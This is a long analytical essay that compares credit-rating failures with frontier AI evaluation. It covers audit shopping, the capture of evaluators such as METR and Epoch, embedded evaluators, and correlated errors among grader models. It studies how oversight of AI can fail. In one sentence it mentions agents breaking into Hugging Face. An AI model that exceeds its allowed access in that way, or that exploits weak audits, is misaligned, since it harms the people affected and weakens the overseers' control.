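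- **Default prediction.** In one version of the test, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low. When its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups were equally risky.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is reputation. Like DeAngelo's auditors, a rating agency puts its future profits at risk when it bends to please a current client. A new competitor reduces those profits, so the agency has less to lose. This suggests that a concentrated market may have some benefits, since high profits give agencies a reason to stay honest.

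Companies' accounts predicted default at least as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which makes it less likely that defaults there were simply harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market shares, so that events late in the period couldn't affect their measure of competition.

*A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Something about an industry could have both attracted Fitch and raised its companies' ratings, in which case competition would not be the cause of the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for constant differences between industries, so the disagreement is partly about whether those controls were adequate.

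Evidence from other kinds of ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P's and Moody's ratings tended to be higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which S&P's entry into insurance ratings to compete with A.M. Best made those ratings more informative. They also mention studies in which competition improved the work of share analysts, who are paid indirectly by investors and learn sooner than rating agencies whether their forecasts were right.

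It therefore seems likely that competition can lower the quality of ratings, but it doesn't always do so.

### How an issuer can shop for a rating

Competition can also inflate ratings even when every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) describes issuers that obtain several ratings and publish only the best. The published ratings are too high even though each agency's estimates are right on average.

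Suppose a bank packages some loans into a security that deserves BB+, one notch below investment grade. Each agency is equally likely to rate it BB, BB+ or BBB−, and the agencies' errors are independent. The bank gets provisional ratings from three agencies and publishes the highest. The chance that none of them gives an investment-grade rating is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so the bank gets to publish one about 70% of the time.

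| Agencies the bank asks | Chance of an investment-grade rating | Average inflation of the published rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 0 notches |
| 2 | 56% | 0.44 notches |
| 3 | 70% | 0.67 notches |
| 10 | 98% | 0.98 notches |

The agencies are equally accurate in every row. The only difference is that the bank has more ratings to choose from.

An investor who knew that the bank had asked three agencies for ratings could adjust for rating inflation, but the bank has no reason to mention the ratings it rejected. A regulation that requires a BBB− rating does not adjust for this inflation either.

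The inflation gets worse as securities become harder to judge. If the agencies' errors were three notches instead of one, asking three agencies would inflate the rating by an average of two notches. For a very simple security, all the agencies would agree and the bank would gain nothing by asking more than one. In a summary of their research, Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why the problem arose when it did. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but shopping for ratings became much more worthwhile when issuers began to sell very complex securities.

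Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model agencies that may deliberately inflate ratings to win issuers' business. In Becker and Milbourn's summary of the model, agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value, and added competition makes the problem worse.

Issuers have less scope to shop for ratings on ordinary corporate bonds than on complex packages of loans. S&P and Moody's rate nearly all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can add a favourable Fitch rating but can't hide the other two. This is why Becker and Milbourn don't think shopping explains their results. Agencies can rate ordinary companies from public accounts, but they need the issuer's private information to rate a complex package of loans, so the issuer can avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding that information.

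### Why mortgage ratings failed before 2008

The most damaging rating failures involved mortgage-backed securities. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold securities with different claims on the repayments. Investors in the senior securities were paid first, so they lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. Agencies could therefore give a senior security an AAA rating even when the mortgages were risky.

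The U.S. government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. If the AAA ratings had meant what investors thought, downgrades should have been rare.

The safety of a senior security depends heavily on whether loans default together. Suppose it loses money only if two groups of mortgages both fail. Each has a probability p of failing, and ρ is the correlation between the two failures, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always happen together. Then:

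Probability that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 10%, the security has a 1% chance of losing money when ρ is 0, a 1.9% chance when ρ is 0.1, and a 5.5% chance when ρ is 0.5. An agency that assumed ρ was 0.1 when it was actually 0.5 would put the risk at about a third of its real level, even if it had estimated the risk of each group of mortgages correctly.

The agencies made broadly similar mistakes. Their models relied on data from years when American house prices had rarely fallen everywhere at once, and underestimated how many borrowers in different places would default at the same time. When prices fell across the country, a security with two AAA ratings was not much safer than one with a single AAA rating, because both agencies had missed the same risk.

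Shared errors and shopping can inflate the same rating. Suppose all three agencies in the earlier example overrate the bank's security by two notches because of a common assumption, and each also makes its own one-notch error. The published rating would be too high by an average of 2.67 notches. Forcing the bank to publish all three ratings would expose the 0.67 notches that come from shopping, but not the two notches that come from the shared assumption.

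It is hard to say how much each cause contributed to the failure. Agencies also earned large fees from banks that could take their business elsewhere, and some of the information about the mortgages was false. Becker and Milbourn caution that their findings offer little evidence about this market, because Fitch was already a substantial competitor in it before their study began.

### What Dodd-Frank changed

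Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act created an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC to examine every approved agency each year, and required stronger internal controls. It also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their own rules, which was meant to reduce the guaranteed demand for ratings. It made agencies easier to sue in some circumstances, but still let issuers choose and pay their agencies.

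The examinations found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods when determining ratings, and that four smaller agencies had not kept their analysts separate from the business side (Carrier Management, 2013).

Some of these problems persisted a decade later. The SEC's January 2025 report describes a senior salesperson at a small agency who discussed with an analyst the need to change numerous ratings. The agency then called an unscheduled committee meeting to act on those ratings. It denied that the conversation was an attempt to influence the ratings, but accepted that such conversations could look improper. The report also describes a medium-sized agency that failed to apply all its relevant methods to one company's rating for about five years, even though several committees had reviewed the rating.

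Investors would probably never have discovered either problem from the published ratings. The examinations are therefore useful, although they haven't stopped agencies from making serious mistakes.

### Private ratings in 2025 and 2026

Dodd-Frank also left a large source of guaranteed demand for ratings in place, because states rather than the federal government regulate American insurers. State rules, coordinated through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), still require insurers to hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings.

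Many insurers now use private letter ratings, which the agency discloses only to the investor that pays for them. Drexler and Polacek (2026) report in *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, that life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold to $478 billion in 2025. Insurers say they need privacy to protect sensitive information, but the evidence suggests that lower capital requirements were at least part of the attraction. After the NAIC proposed new capital charges in 2017, the insurers facing the largest increases expanded their use of private ratings the most.

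Drexler and Polacek compared privately rated bonds with publicly rated bonds of the same grade between 2020 and 2025. Overall, the privately rated bonds defaulted as often as publicly rated bonds one notch lower. Among investment-grade bonds, the gap was three notches. Privately rated bonds also yielded about 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds of the same grade, but much of that difference compensated investors for holding bonds that were harder to sell, so yields alone would overstate how inflated the ratings were.

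Other regulators have had similar concerns. The Bank for International Settlements warned in October 2025 that private ratings might be systematically inflated, according to Financial Times reports reprinted in a document from ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator. The same reports describe a study by the NAIC in which private ratings from smaller agencies were about three notches higher than the NAIC's own assessments, and those from larger agencies were about two notches higher.

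Researchers at Columbia Business School also concluded that private ratings understate risk. They estimate that life insurers may need up to $4.5 billion more capital each year, according to Institutional Investor. KBRA (2026), an agency that issues private ratings, replied that its public and private ratings differ only in how it distributes them. If so, it does not use weaker methods for private clients, but insurers could still choose whichever agency's methods favoured a particular bond.

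The insurers in these cases are investors who paid for the ratings themselves. Having investors pay therefore doesn't remove the conflict of interest if they also benefit from a high rating. An insurer may know that a BBB bond is riskier than its rating implies and still be happy to own it, because the bond gives it a higher yield without requiring as much capital as an accurate rating would.

Regulators have started to ask for more evidence behind private ratings. Since 2024, an insurer that can't give the NAIC a report explaining a bond's private rating has had to treat the bond as if it were rated CCC. Drexler and Polacek say regulators gained the power to challenge individual ratings in January 2026, though KBRA says the start was delayed.

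Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones, a small agency, from a rule against rating any client that provides 10% or more of the agency's revenue. The rule would be very hard to apply to frontier AI. An auditor that earned its revenue equally from the six signatories of the White House accord would get about 17% from each, so it could not audit any of them.

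### Can AI developers shop for audits?

Who chooses the AI auditor matters more than how many auditors there are. A developer that wants a favourable report has more chances to get one with ten auditors than with three. If an insurer that would lose money from an inaccurate report chose instead, the same ten auditors might compete to be thorough.

Auditing frontier AI is more like rating a complex package of mortgages than rating an ordinary corporate bond, because the developer controls access to the evidence and capable auditors can reach quite different conclusions. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, depended heavily on how METR analysed the data. If a developer could commission several confidential assessments and publish only one, it could choose the most favourable from a wide range of results.

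Cheap automated tests make this easy. At the $1,500 per test used earlier, a developer could buy ten for $15,000 and publish the best result. Something similar has already happened with public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Meta compared many models on one ranking rather than taking one model to many auditors, but choosing which scores to publish inflates the result in the same way. Automation could therefore make assurance cheaper but less reliable, unless buyers can see how many tests a developer ran.

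It would be much harder for a developer to commission several deep audits and choose the most favorable result. Three audits like Birch's would cost $3.75 million and give three outside teams access to the company's secrets, and three suitable auditors may not be available. A developer that wanted a lenient audit would more likely read auditors' past reports and hire the one that seemed easiest to satisfy. It could also limit the audit's scope in the contract.

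Outsiders can make it harder for developers to shop for favourable auditors by testing released models without an invitation, much as S&P and Moody's rate bonds whose issuers haven't paid them. This works for a model's public behaviour but not for internal logs or safety procedures. For those, it helps if the auditor has the right to publish, as METR does at Anthropic. It also helps that Anthropic and OpenAI have named their evaluators in advance, because outsiders can then ask why one of them hasn't published a report.

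## How AI auditors can be captured

An auditor is captured when it bends its judgement towards the interests of those it depends on. This goes further than shopping for a lenient audit, where a developer picks an auditor that is already lenient. According to the forecast's fifth premise, capture becomes more likely once trust is concentrated in a few auditors.

AI auditors depend on others for money, access, staff and sometimes political support. There is good evidence of this dependence, but much less evidence that it has changed an auditor's conclusions.

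### Ties and biases

A tie is a relationship that could influence an auditor, such as a grant from a developer or a spouse who works for one. A bias is the tie's effect on the auditor's findings. Journalists can often establish a tie from public records, but establishing a bias usually requires comparing the auditor's findings with others.

| Route of capture | What the auditor could gain or lose | Evidence that would show a bias |
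| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | Fees or free computing | Milder findings than unpaid evaluators reach on the same model |
| Control of access | The next model, or the company's records | Drafts that became milder after the developer reviewed them |
| Personal ties and job moves | Friendships or a future job | Milder conclusions than colleagues without ties draw from the same evidence |
| Shared funders | The next grant | Gentler treatment of companies in which a funder has a stake |
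| Ownership | The parent company's support | Higher scores for the parent's models after the purchase, with no change in the models |
| Government pressure | Budgets and posts | Reports that officials altered or withheld for political reasons |

These comparisons need a lot of data. Suppose auditors without ties report 60% of serious flaws and auditors with ties report 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need this many flaws in each group:

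n ≈ 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

They would therefore need about 340 flaws, including those that auditors missed or hid. If the six signatories of the White House accord each bought one audit a year, and every audit involved one serious flaw, collecting the data would take more than 50 years. A large bias could easily go unproven in a market this small. Financial auditing deals with the same problem by forbidding certain ties, so nobody has to prove that a particular tie did harm.

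### Payment

The best-known payment dispute in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, the mathematics test that Epoch AI released in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the test.

In January 2025, a contributor to LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark hadn't known that OpenAI funded it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them.

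OpenAI's funding clearly affected what Epoch disclosed, because Epoch accepted a term that kept readers and contributors from learning about an obvious conflict of interest. There is no comparable evidence that the funding affected Epoch's scoring. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure. The two tests differed in model version, amount of computing and problem set, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false. But an evaluator determined to please its funder would be very unlikely to publish the lower score.

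Epoch also said it would set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. If a model did much worse on these than on the others, that would suggest it had learned from the others. Only a large gap would be convincing, though, because with 50 problems, the score of a model that solves 25% typically varies by about 6 percentage points by chance.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture involves far more money. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better.

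Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue, so losing the contract wouldn't threaten the firm. But Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the evaluations, could depend on the contract much more heavily, and the people whose careers are at stake will probably work there.

METR takes no money from the developers it examines, but it accepts free tokens. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so taking them leaves METR less than fully independent. The objection is fair, but METR can't pay salaries with tokens, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR mostly used Anthropic's for data analysis. If Anthropic stopped supplying them, METR's work would become slower or more expensive, but METR would survive.

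### Control of access

Losing access would hurt METR more. A developer can use this dependence without making a threat, because an evaluator knows it needs the company's agreement to do its next assessment.

Contracts and drafts provide some evidence of whether an AI company has captured its auditor. Anthropic left METR's October review of its risk report unredacted, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe the changes they made after Anthropic's feedback as minor, such as clearer wording and a better method. For its November assessment, METR had the useful extra protection of being able to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

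Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't examine it. A British House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to provide the unredacted report, again saying that it could help other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

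According to Krywko, Anthropic has promised not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The promise is valuable, but the same evidence can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An outsider who can't see the redacted text has little way to tell whether it was removed because it was embarrassing or because it was commercially sensitive.

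METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about Anthropic's research speed-up and its early-warning threshold, which is evidence against simple capture. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A captured evaluator might have left these points out. But a developer gains more credibility from an evaluator that sometimes criticises it than from one that never does, so a few criticisms can't rule out bias on the questions that matter most.

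### Personal ties and shared funders

METR's personal ties became a public issue in September 2026, when Anthropic proposed it as an embedded evaluator. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR.

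METR replied that it doesn't take funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing rules out the most direct conflict, a spouse on the board during the investigation, but the funding policy doesn't answer the complaint about personal ties. However, Curi's report describes those ties without identifying any finding that changed because of them.

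METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

The usual defence of hiring former employees of AI developers is that AI safety research has always been a small field, and that these people know best how the models work. This is probably true. An evaluator that hired none of them would have fewer conflicts of interest but might also miss more. An evaluator that does hire them could reduce the conflict by keeping them off assessments of their former employers or their friends' employers. However, METR has only about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, and may not have anyone suitable to replace them.

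Shared funders create a less direct tie between auditors and AI companies. The study of system cards found that funding for evaluators was more concentrated than chance would explain. For example, Coefficient Giving provides nearly all of Epoch's disclosed donations, and its main funders are also investors in Anthropic. Gyges adds that Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

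METR seems to have mostly cut its own tie to Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the research institute RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving knew where the money would end up, but admits to having no proof.

These ties could bias an evaluator in either direction. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might prefer mild findings about the company. But many of these donors give because they think AI is dangerous, and they might prefer alarming findings. Critics have singled out METR staff both for closeness to AI companies and for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long warned about AI risks. Showing that shared funding had biased Epoch, for example, would require finding that it scored Anthropic's models more generously than other evaluators did, while scoring competing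 models about the same.

### Ownership

An AI developer can also buy an evaluation company or hire most of its staff. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose open-source software tests AI applications for security weaknesses. In August 2025, Anthropic hired the founders and most of the team of Humanloop, which made software for evaluating AI applications. Humanloop then closed its platform, so its customers had to move elsewhere.

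Neither company audited frontier developers, so these deals didn't remove an existing check on OpenAI or Anthropic. They matter more for the routine part of the market. A bank that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's now depends on a tool that one of the two suppliers owns. The owner could gain an advantage without falsifying anything, by developing new tests for weaknesses that its own models had already overcome.

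Open code limits this problem because users can inspect the tests and keep using an older version. They can also test the same model with a different tool. If OpenAI's models began to do unusually well only on Promptfoo, people would probably notice.

A frontier AI auditor that sold a large stake to one developer could lose the others' permission to see their secrets, even before anyone found bias in its work. Something similar happened to Scale AI, which mainly sold training data to AI developers but also published rankings of their models. After Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved to end or wind down their work with it. They had reason to worry that a competitor would learn their plans. The risk of losing customers gives a successful auditor a commercial reason to remain independent.

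### Government pressure

Government institutes depend on budgets and political support rather than developers' fees. The American testing centre, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre.

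*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An administration might also push for a harsh report on a company it dislikes. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

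The best proof of political capture would be a report that changed after officials read it, but none has come to light. However, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Political pressure could be the reason, but so could disorder at the centre, which has lost staff and has no permanent director. One director left within days of being hired, and the next resigned after a few months. Whatever the reason, outsiders no longer have the reports they would need to detect bias.

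### Evaluators inside the company

The current plan for stronger oversight would bring auditors and developers much closer together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators ongoing access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. This is the first step in a plan to slow AI development, because outsiders would have to verify that companies were slowing down.

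Amodei admits that in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Embedded evaluators could find what the company had left out. By October, six METR employees had equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

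Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks come to see its staff almost as friends, and then find it hard to criticise them. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Yet Chiodo also thinks auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are useless without anyone to explain them. Both points seem right, and they make the problem hard to avoid, because talking to a company's staff to understand the company also makes an evaluator more likely to like them.

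Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. But the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners at large banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and a review it commissioned afterwards found that they had been too deferential. Those examiners at least worked for a public authority that the banks couldn't dismiss, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access.

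The AI Evaluator Forum responded to the developers' proposals with its open letter of 18 September, which has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Besides proposing limits on ownership, other business and redaction, the letter asks developers to let evaluators keep full editorial control, speak directly to the board and talk privately with staff. The forum also wants evaluators to disclose their methods and terms, be free to explain where they disagree with one another or with the company, and have funding that continues after an unflattering report.

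These conditions cover payment, ownership and control of access quite well, but they do less about friendships between evaluators and developers' staff. Evaluators would have to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, but the letter doesn't require them to rotate between companies, whereas lead partners on audits of American public companies must rotate after five years. After a rotation, the new team would need time to learn how the developer works, but someone without old friendships there could check the earlier conclusions.

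Some signatories lead organisations, such as Transluce and FAR.AI, that could win this work, so they too have an interest in the rules. This interest is not evidence of bias, and most of the conditions would restrict the evaluators as well as the developers.

### Do developers act on the findings?

An honest evaluator achieves little if developers ignore its findings. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most direct study of what happens after outsiders report a problem. The researchers collected 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings and then narrowed them down:

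| Findings | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a named model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

For 86% of the significant-risk findings, no company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that it explicitly credited to the finding. The researchers also found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

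The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. Companies may fix a weakness quietly, either because describing it would help attackers or because they had already found it. If they had quietly fixed 50 of the 154 problems, the share without a response would drop to 58%. But outsiders can't verify a fix that a company never mentions, so there would still be a serious gap in accountability.

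The study doesn't measure capture directly. The 211 adverse findings show that outside evaluators do publish unwelcome results, but the researchers could count only published findings, so their count misses any problems that captured evaluators didn't report. Comparing evaluators that need developers' permission with academics who test public models could help detect capture. If the first group reported far fewer problems on the same models, developers' control of access would be a plausible explanation.

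The lack of response also supports a more radical criticism in the essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, which argues that evaluation organisations are not really independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. If a developer can advertise that outsiders tested its model without having to act on the results, it gains credibility whether or not the evaluator is captured. More constructively, the Belfer researchers compare AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

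### Does concentration make capture worse?

An auditor can more easily refuse to soften a report if it is the only one that insurers and customers trust. Suppose a softened report would be worth $10 million to a developer. If twenty auditors have equally good reputations, the developer can threaten to switch, because switching might cost it only $500,000 in repeated interviews and security checks. If only one auditor is trusted, leaving might cost the developer $30 million in lost business. The earlier calculation, in which an honest auditor lost a client, assumed that the client could switch to another trusted auditor.

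However, if one auditor does every audit, capturing it makes them all unreliable. Suppose each auditor has a 5% chance of being captured, independently of the others. On average, 5% of audits will be unreliable whether one auditor does them all or twenty split them equally. But the chance that every audit is unreliable is 5% with one auditor and almost zero with twenty.

The advantage of having many auditors largely disappears if developers choose among them. If each of twenty auditors independently has a 5% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a developer that could identify a captured auditor would hire it. Having many auditors would provide much protection only if someone other than the developer assigned them.

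The chance of capture won't stay at 5%, either. Buying or politically pressuring the only trusted auditor achieves much more than doing the same to one auditor in twenty, so more people will try. CAISSI is a small example, because it is the only such centre in the United States and a change in its reporting lines could affect all its tests. But a leading auditor also attracts more scrutiny. Within a week of Amodei's essay, journalists and critics were examining METR's funders, office and marriages. A small certifier of scheduling agents would rarely get that much attention.

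Market concentration probably makes it easier for auditors to resist a client's threats, but makes it more damaging if an auditor is bought or put under political pressure. Capture doesn't seem to require concentration. Epoch agreed to keep OpenAI's funding secret even though several other organizations published benchmarks, and developers controlled evaluators' access even when they hired them only occasionally.

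METR is prominent enough to be a target for capture, but it doesn't yet have the power to refuse that a sole auditor would have. If it stopped working with Anthropic, the company could still satisfy the White House accord with another evaluator. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators. If such a law required developers to admit evaluators they couldn't dismiss, METR could publish a harsh report without risking its access to the next model.

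## When auditors share tools and errors

An honest auditor can still miss a flaw, and other honest auditors who rely on the same tools, models, methods or people will probably miss it too. This shared reliance is called monoculture, and the shared error it causes is the other danger in the forecast's fifth premise.

An auditing market can be a monoculture without being concentrated. A market of twenty equal auditors has an HHI of only 500, but if all twenty run the same test suite and score it with the same grader model, a developer learns very little by hiring a second one. Three auditors that use different methods may catch more problems than those twenty. A concentrated market could also avoid monoculture, for example if a single dominant auditor kept three teams that used separate methods.

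### How shared errors add up

Suppose three auditors examine the same model, and each has a 0.2 probability of missing a particular flaw. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2³ = 0.008. Now suppose that half the time they share one outcome, because their common tool either catches the flaw for all of them or hides it from all of them. The probability that all three miss it becomes:

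0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104

That is thirteen times higher, although each auditor is as good as before.

| Auditors | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss it, if they share an outcome half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 10% |

Adding more auditors can't bring the miss rate in the last column below 10%. Twenty auditors who share an outcome half the time would miss the flaw about twelve times as often as three independent ones. The rating agencies' shared assumption about house prices had a similar effect before 2008.

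Auditors that use different AI models can still share errors. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) splits each system's error into a part specific to that system and a part common to all of them, which can come from a fixed rule in the software around the models. Comparing the systems' answers reveals only the specific part. For example, if ten auditors use a test harness that stops every run after 30 minutes, they will all miss behaviour that starts after an hour, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Overlapping funders could have a similar effect by steering evaluators towards the same risks.

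### How a more accurate tool can make things worse

Sharing a tool isn't always justified, even when the tool is better than what each auditor would use alone, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but if both firms use it, the second firm to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm has wrongly ranked the best candidate third, both firms overlook that person, whereas the second firm's recruiters would have ranked the candidates independently.

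Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can both end up worse off when they rank applicants with the same algorithm instead of using their own recruiters. The proof assumes that the firm hiring second does better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate shared one, and that it does better when its rival chooses less accurately. Under these assumptions, for recruiters of any accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people in total if both used recruiters.

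The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small, about 4% in one example with three candidates. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms gain from using it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

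Some of these assumptions fit auditing better than others. Auditors do choose tools to improve their own work, and have little reason to care whether it duplicates someone else's. But they don't compete for flaws as firms compete for candidates, because one auditor finding a flaw doesn't stop another from finding it too. The closest equivalent to that competition is that a second report of the same flaw adds little.

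Suppose a shared tool misses 15% of flaws, while each auditor's own methods miss 20%. Each auditor alone does better with the tool. But two auditors who both use it on the same model still miss 15% together, while two who use their own independent methods miss only 4%.

If each auditor examines a different developer, a shared tool misses fewer flaws on average, 15% compared with 20% for independent methods. But when the shared tool misses a flaw at one developer, it also misses the same kind of flaw at the others. If all six signatories of the White House accord had the same kind of flaw, the chance that six auditors all missed it would be 15% with the shared tool and about 1 in 16,000 with independent methods. Whether the shared tool is the better choice depends on how much worse it is for six developers to fail at once than for one to fail at a time.

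### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Auditors could try to avoid monoculture by using grader models from different companies. This helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models on about 12,000 from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, even to people.

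*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found the link with accuracy, which is the more worrying result. The paper measured how much more two models' mistakes overlap than chance would predict given their accuracy. Among 130 models, this overlap between different developers' models grew with ability. Auditors will want the most capable graders, which may also be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

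Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel of graders. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had also labelled. If k graders have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine grader models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the models had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

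Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was still worth only about 2.7 votes on items where people mostly agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with definite answers. Panels of people were worth roughly twice as many votes as the model panel, which is a reason to keep human reviewers even if each makes more mistakes than a good grader model.

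The evidence on how often every model fails together is less clear. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), compared with the roughly 2% expected from their pairwise correlations. Yet *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models from different families was never unanimously wrong on 530 maths questions. Part of Chen's figure may therefore come from faulty marking or answer keys.

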